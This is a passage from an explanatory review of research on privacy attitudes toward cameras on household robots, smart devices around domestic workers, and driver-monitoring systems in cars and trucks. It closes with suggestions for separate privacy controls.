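The odds of a stricter answer were 7.6 times as high at the closest distance as at the farthest for the first question, and 10.1 times as high for the second. The researchers propose that robots lower their resolution as they approach private things, according to limits the user sets.

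The stricter answers do not make up for the shorter distance. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide, a picture taken from 3 m away covers about 3.5 m of the room, and a bank card fills less than one pixel in a picture 32 pixels wide. From 35 cm, the picture covers about 40 cm, and the card spans more than three pixels even at 16 by 16. To keep the card as hard to make out as it was from 3 m, the robot would need a picture of about 4 by 4 pixels, which would be nearly useless.

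The preference also conflicts with safety, because a robot usually needs the most detail close up, for example to tell one medicine bottle from another. The surveys do not show how people would settle this conflict, because the researchers asked what the pictures revealed and did not mention any danger that a blurrier picture might hide. Someone who prefers 8 by 8 pixels in an online questionnaire might want more detail for a robot that gives her father his medicine.

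### Owners, children and guests

Bell, Kwesi and colleagues at Duke University interviewed 19 US adults by video call in spring 2024 for *Is it always watching?* (2025). All owned a smart-home device and had used an AI chatbot. The researchers did not mention privacy until the last part of the interview, so that participants would raise it only if it mattered to them. They also told participants that the study was helping a company with a real social robot, but the robot was an imaginary product that combined the features of five robots on sale.

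Participants' concerns depended on who would use the robot. Most (the researchers use "most" for 55% to 75%) had little or no concern about buying it for themselves. Most had at least one privacy or security concern about buying it for a child, and one mother worried that the camera would record her daughter getting changed. Most were comfortable buying it for an elderly relative, and one man liked the idea of a notification if anything happened to his mother. This last result calls for caution because nearly all of the participants were under 65 and were speaking for their parents.

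In a shared home, about half of the participants worried that other household members could access their data. Only a few thought mainly about bystanders, such as a roommate who might feel uncomfortable. If buyers tend to think about themselves first, a maker can infer almost nothing from their decision to buy about whether their guests would agree.

Some participants expected to lose their privacy whatever they did. One said it was terrifying how much technology companies know about her, but saw this as part of a "social contract" with them. Others wanted a light or sound to signal recording, a way to review and delete data, covers for the sensors and a "kill switch". One woman feared that other people could use the robot to harass her, and a few weeks later strangers harassed people through Ecovacs vacuums.

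There is much less evidence about remote operators in the home. *Privacy at Home* (2020), a paper on sensors and robots for older people, cites a finding that people's privacy concerns depended on whether they knew who was operating the robot. With the approval step that 1X promises for NEO, the owner would know when a remote session was starting, but a guest would know only if the owner told her or the robot signaled it.

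People also judge a robot's respect for privacy by how it behaves. In *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026), a robot taught Japanese to 40 adults from a university community while a stranger sat nearby. With half of them, the robot mocked their pronunciation and handwriting aloud. With the other half, it looked around for the stranger, turned its body and screen away, and showed the same remarks silently on its screen. The second group rated the robot as more aware of privacy than the first group did, but the evidence that they felt less embarrassed was inconclusive.

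The second robot had to sweep its camera around the room and detect the stranger's face or body to seem more private. The software did this on a local computer and, after the lesson, cleared the data it had used to recognise the learner, so it probably did little harm. But participants could not have told this robot apart from one that uploaded the same images. Nilgar and colleagues also cite a study in which people worried less about observation when a robot turned its back, though a robot with rear cameras could still watch them.

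### Robots in people's homes

Few studies have put a robot that takes pictures into real homes. Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Robots for Families*, lent a wheeled robot with a screen to eight families in the United States, each with a child aged 7 to 14, for about four days per family. The robot reminded people to do things such as brush their teeth or stop watching television.

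The researchers tried to limit what the robot captured. It drove to places the family had chosen and took a photo only when it needed to check whether a reminder was due. A program on a small computer in the home first looked for people and relevant objects, and passed the photo to an AI model in the cloud only if it found something worth checking. A button on the screen put the robot into privacy mode, which it also entered by itself after the day's last reminder. (The researchers did save the photos, so the design limited capture and sharing more than retention.)

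The families were not very worried about privacy. Five mentioned that the robot stayed within a set area, and four considered it no worse than the smart devices they already had. Parents in two families were concerned that young children might undress in front of it. One parent who worked from home with confidential client information switched on privacy mode during the day. Some participants found the robot intrusive despite these measures.

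One boy usually had his screen time in the living room, but during the study he spent most of it on a tablet in his room upstairs, where the robot could not go. Xu and colleagues suggest that he may have been escaping its reminders. A robot that gave reminders and also watched for danger would have lost sight of him for the same reason.

The results cannot show how a family would feel after a year. Xu and colleagues note that families' use of a robot generally drops soon after it arrives. If none of eight families abandoned a robot, the share of similar families who would abandon it could still be as high as 31%. The participants had also expressed interest in such research earlier, and families that disliked the idea of a mobile camera were unlikely to volunteer. Most were white families with above-average incomes.

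In an earlier experiment, Kelly Caine, Selma Šabanović and Mary Carter monitored older adults with a camera, a stationary robot or a mobile robot, and recorded what they did to protect their privacy. According to *Privacy at Home*, the participants took more precautions with the camera than with either robot.

This could mean that robots make people more comfortable, which would be good for a fall monitor that has to stay on. It could also mean that people forget a robot is recording them. They would then take fewer precautions, and a robot with a camera would collect more intimate footage than the same camera on a wall. The experiment fits either explanation. A recording light on the robot could help to tell them apart, since people who had forgotten about the camera would start to take more care.

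### People who cannot refuse

Paid workers in other people's homes are the bystanders with the most to lose. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, averaging 74 minutes, with 18 domestic workers in the UK, including nannies, carers and cleaners. All worked around AI-equipped cameras or speakers in their employers' homes and had smart devices in their own. None of the devices was a robot, but a household robot would carry the same kinds of software around the home.

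All 18 workers were concerned about cameras collecting identifying information and monitoring their work. A live-in nanny described cameras in her own bedroom at a previous job. Another worker said, "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself." Some feared that an employer would see missing an alert, taking a break or stepping out of view as laziness. Cameras that detected crying worried some live-in workers more than ordinary cameras did, because employers could use the log of alerts meant to protect the baby to measure how quickly the workers responded.

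Many of the same workers saw benefits in the cameras, including better care for children and elderly people, proof that they had done their work, and evidence in a dispute. One nanny thought footage could settle matters when she and a child remembered an incident differently. A worker in a government official's home, which had bodyguards and more than 20 cameras, felt "100% secure". Acceptance was greatest where employers had explained the monitoring and agreed on its limits, and workers were more willing to accept cameras in places such as hallways. They wanted unmonitored break areas.

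The workers also cared about what happened to the records afterwards. One found a previous employee's data still stored on a smart speaker and wondered whether hers would stay there too. Another proposed a contract requiring the employer to erase all video when the job ended, unless the worker agreed otherwise.

Continuing to work in front of the cameras does not show that these workers consented to them. Several migrant workers said they could not refuse a job with intrusive monitoring because they feared losing their income or visa, or being blacklisted by an agency. Contracts mentioned "CCTV" or "security systems" without saying that the devices could interpret sounds or behaviour. The nanny who had found cameras in her bedroom now refuses to work in homes with cameras. Households can therefore lose carers, and He and colleagues cite research from Hong Kong in which monitoring for safety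 damaged workers' trust and affected the quality of care.

Interviews with 18 people can show what kinds of harm occur but not how often. A problem affecting one worker in ten would have a 15% chance of not appearing in a sample that size. The researchers did not interview employers or inspect the devices. They found workers through Facebook groups and university mailing lists and interviewed them only in English, so the most isolated workers are probably missing.

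Researchers have paid less attention to factory and warehouse workers beside robots with cameras. The closest large body of evidence is on electronic performance monitoring in general. In 2022, Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples totalling more than 23,000 workers and found slightly higher stress among monitored workers but no evidence that they performed better. Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Workers beside a robot may not be able to tell whether its camera is used only to stop the arm or also to rate their performance.

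### Car drivers

Private drivers seem to accept cameras more readily. *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) reports a survey of more than 1,000 American drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US car insurers fund. The survey asked about systems that steer for drivers on motorways. A majority said they would be comfortable with sensors in the steering wheel, a camera watching their hands, or a camera aimed at their face. Those who were most comfortable tended to say they would feel safer if the car checked that they were using the system properly.

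The survey asked drivers how comfortable they were with monitoring as a safeguard, and its published summary does not mention storage or sharing. A driver who accepts a camera that triggers a warning beep may object if the same camera sends a clip to her insurer. The survey also found a less reassuring reason for acceptance. Drivers who preferred hands-free systems accepted monitoring most readily, and some of them said they would use the freedom to do other things at the wheel.

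*Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports a survey of people whose cars already had a driver-monitoring camera. DriverFocus beeps when the driver looks away from the road or seems drowsy, with or without driver assistance. It can also recognise a registered driver's face and adjust the seat and mirrors. In September 2024, 3,475 US owners completed the IIHS researchers' online questionnaire, which Subaru helped design.

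About 87% said they drove with the system on every time or most times. About 86% had set up a driver profile, agreeing to let the car recognise their face for convenience. Of all respondents, 70% wanted the system on their next car. Those who used it irregularly or never had a much lower opinion of it.

| Share who agreed | Usually drive with it on | Sometimes, rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| It can help prevent crashes | 85% | 58% |
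| They want it on their next car | 75% | 39% |
| The alerts are annoying | 41% | 67% |
| The alerts are distracting | 25% | 57% |
| The alerts come too soon | 26% | 51% |
| It works well with sunglasses, hats and similar items | 43% | 18% |

Of the 133 drivers who had turned DriverFocus off in their profile and explained why, only 8%, or about 11 people, mentioned privacy, while 41% cited too many alerts and 40% cited annoyance.

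In the previous 30 days, 28% of users had received ten or more distraction alerts. Among those who had received any, 43% felt that most or all of the alerts had come when they were not distracted. Cox and colleagues think that many of these alerts were correct, since drivers were often adjusting the radio or looking at the instruments. But 81% of those who had received a drowsiness alert said they had received one when not drowsy.

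The sample is almost certainly biased in the system's favour. Subaru invited 200,000 owners, and 1.7% completed the survey. About 69% of respondents were over 60, an age group that tends to drive distracted less and so to trigger fewer alerts. People who object to an in-car camera could also have bought a different car, or a version without the camera. Of the respondents, 70% wanted the system again, compared with 61% in an earlier IIHS survey who said they would want something like it. The researchers suggest that familiarity may increase support, which is plausible, but owners who had chosen the car were probably more favourable from the start.

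### Truck drivers

Truck drivers are far more hostile to driver-facing cameras, though the hardware can be much the same. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research organisation, surveyed about 2,100 of them for a 2023 report. CDLLife's *Study to assess safety impacts of driver-facing cameras in commercial vehicles* repeats ATRI's finding that the 650 who already had a driver-facing camera gave it an average approval score of 2.24 out of 10. Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers* reports that drivers in the same research who used road-facing cameras gave those 8.19. So these drivers do not object to cameras in general. A road-facing camera mostly collects evidence about other people, and that evidence often favours the truck driver.

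Drivers rated the cameras lowest on privacy, and *Research* (Wendt 2023), a trade-press account of the report, describes why. Long-distance drivers may sleep in their cabs, and some drivers said that cameras had switched on at random or that managers had discussed footage from their time off duty. Some women reported voyeurism, comments on their appearance and sexual harassment by the staff who reviewed the video. Women rated the cameras' protection of their privacy 34% lower than men did, according to *ATRI Research* from MCIEF, which trains truck insurers.

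Drivers whose cameras saved clips only around events rated their privacy protection only slightly higher than drivers whose cameras recorded all the time, at 1.86 against 1.58 on the same scale, but they rated event-triggered cameras 21% better for safety. Some drivers said continuous recording made them tense, and one believed it endangered him and the people around him.

How companies used the video made more difference. ATRI's *Issues and Opportunities with Driver-Facing Cameras* reports that approval was 87% higher where companies used footage for specific preventive purposes, which Wendt lists as coaching, improving safety programmes and training. That increase is from a very low base, however. If approval at companies that did none of these things was no higher than the overall average of 2.24, approval at companies that did all of them would have been at most about 4.2.

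About 64% of the drivers thought safety directors should be able to review the video, and 47% thought the driver should have full access. Company executives and dispatchers were the least popular viewers. Wendt also lists ten suggestions for making the cameras more acceptable, which fall into five groups, and gives each suggestion's share. The shares add up to about 100%.

| What drivers suggested | Share of suggestions |
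|---|---|
| Use the video differently: view it only after a crash, find fault less, stop punishing people for it | 37% |
| Record less: switch off when parked, use less sensitive triggers, film only new drivers or those with violations | 32% |
| Give drivers control of the camera or full access to the video | 21% |
| Pay drivers more for accepting it | 7% |
| Explain the policy better | 3% |

Many drivers wanted a mechanical shutter that they could close when off duty. Closing it in a parked truck would have little effect on road safety, since a sleeping driver doesn't need distraction warnings. The obstacle is legal liability, which Wendt reports a company can increase by turning cameras off. Slides from ATRI (2024) advise companies that do not want driver-facing cameras to avoid even equipment that contains inactive ones. Presumably, a lawyer for someone injured in a crash would ask why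 the company had a camera and did not use it.

Together for Safer Roads, a road-safety coalition, surveyed more than 500 professional drivers. Automotive Fleet reports that 52% said they were safer after cameras were installed in their cabs and 53% said they were more careful. Over a quarter recalled an alert that had helped them avoid a crash, and more than one in five said footage had cleared them of blame. These results are compatible with ATRI's, because a driver can believe that a camera makes him more careful and still hate having it there. ATRI also found that drivers who had been through a court case involving such footage viewed the cameras more favorably.

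The cameras have spread since then. In *It's about safety, not a peep show* (2026), Brad Klepper, a lawyer who writes for truck drivers, describes them as a standard part of many fleets' safety programmes. Heavy Duty Trucking's *4 Ways Fleets Can Address Truck Driver Privacy Concerns About Dash Cams* reports anecdotal signs of growing acceptance. Wider use does not show that drivers approve, because companies decide whether to install the cameras and the drivers who object most may have changed employers. ATRI began a study in 2026 that compares safety before and after companies install cameras. It draws on companies that have fully deployed them, so it could miss companies that tried the cameras and gave up.

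### Why opinions and behaviour differ

Researchers often call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the "privacy paradox". The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in 2021 that there is no paradox, because what people say and what they do measure different things. Survey answers reflect how much people value privacy in general, while a purchase reflects a judgment about one risk in one situation. A person who dislikes cameras in bedrooms isn't being inconsistent if she buys a car that tracks her eyes and owns a robot vacuum that stays downstairs.

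This explains much of the evidence from homes and cars. The Bonn surveys asked about sensitive pictures without offering anything in return, whereas the Subaru owners received warnings and a seat that adjusted itself. Answers also depend on whom the concern is about. In the Duke interviews, most participants had little or no concern about a robot for themselves, but most had at least one concern about a robot for a child, so an average of the two answers would describe neither.

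Default settings probably also explain part of the high use. DriverFocus usually comes on each time the car starts, so drivers who do not want it have to turn it off. The survey's 87% therefore includes people who approve of the system, people who do not care and people who have never found the setting. The figure is also self-reported rather than taken from vehicle records.

Behaviour is good evidence of acceptance only when people can refuse without losing much. A Subaru owner can turn off the monitoring in her profile and lose only the warnings, although the camera still has to recognise her face at each start to apply the setting. A nanny who covers a camera may lose her job, and a trucker may have no shutter to close, so their compliance doesn't show whether they accept the cameras. In ATRI's survey, for example, drivers who used the cameras every day gave them a score of only 2.24.

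### Switching off, covering up and moving away

People who avoid a monitor also lose its protection. Nobody seems to have measured how often people cover or disable safety cameras because of privacy. The best figures on switching off come from cars, where bad alerts lead more people to switch off monitoring than privacy concerns do. Only 4% of Subaru owners with a profile had turned the monitoring off in it, and most gave reasons related to the alerts. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* gives similar evidence for systems that warn drivers who drift out of their lane. Two manufacturers that kept visual and audible alerts had substantially lower rates of use than the others.

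If a small share of drivers switch off their monitors, a larger share of the safety benefit can be lost. Suppose a monitor prevents a quarter of distraction crashes among the people who use it. If the 10% of drivers who switch it off are average drivers, it will prevent 22.5% of all distraction crashes. If they are the most distracted drivers and would have 30% of the crashes, it will prevent only 17.5%. Cox and colleagues suspect that the most distracted drivers are more likely to switch it off, because they get the most beeps. EU rules limit this loss by letting drivers switch off the distraction warning only until the next start.

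At home, how much protection people lose to privacy mode depends on when they want privacy. In the family trial, one household's schedule ended at about 9:30 p.m. and began again at 8:30 a.m., so the robot would have spent about 11 hours in privacy mode by default. That is sensible for a robot that reminds children to do their homework, but a robot that watches for falls would not protect an old person who gets up at night to go to the bathroom.

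*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* treats the right to refuse, pause or mute a device as a form of privacy, and recommends conservative defaults and settings that are visible and easy to reverse. That seems right, but with a single off switch, people must choose between all of the monitoring and none of it. A robot could offer separate controls for storing video, sending it to a person, and using the camera at all. With the camera covered, it could still use distance and contact sensors to stop for obstacles, or call for help when someone shouted if the household had left the microphone on. Someone who objected mainly to strangers seeing the video could turn off sharing and keep the fall detector.

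Makers could test, without watching anyone, whether separate controls for each function keep more monitoring switched on than a single off switch does. They would give some households the separate controls and others the single switch. The robot would log only which functions were paused, when and for how long, and could ask people to give a reason with one tap on the screen. The trial would have to last months for the novelty to wear off. It would also need to include guests and paid carers, who should be able to use the controls without asking the owner.
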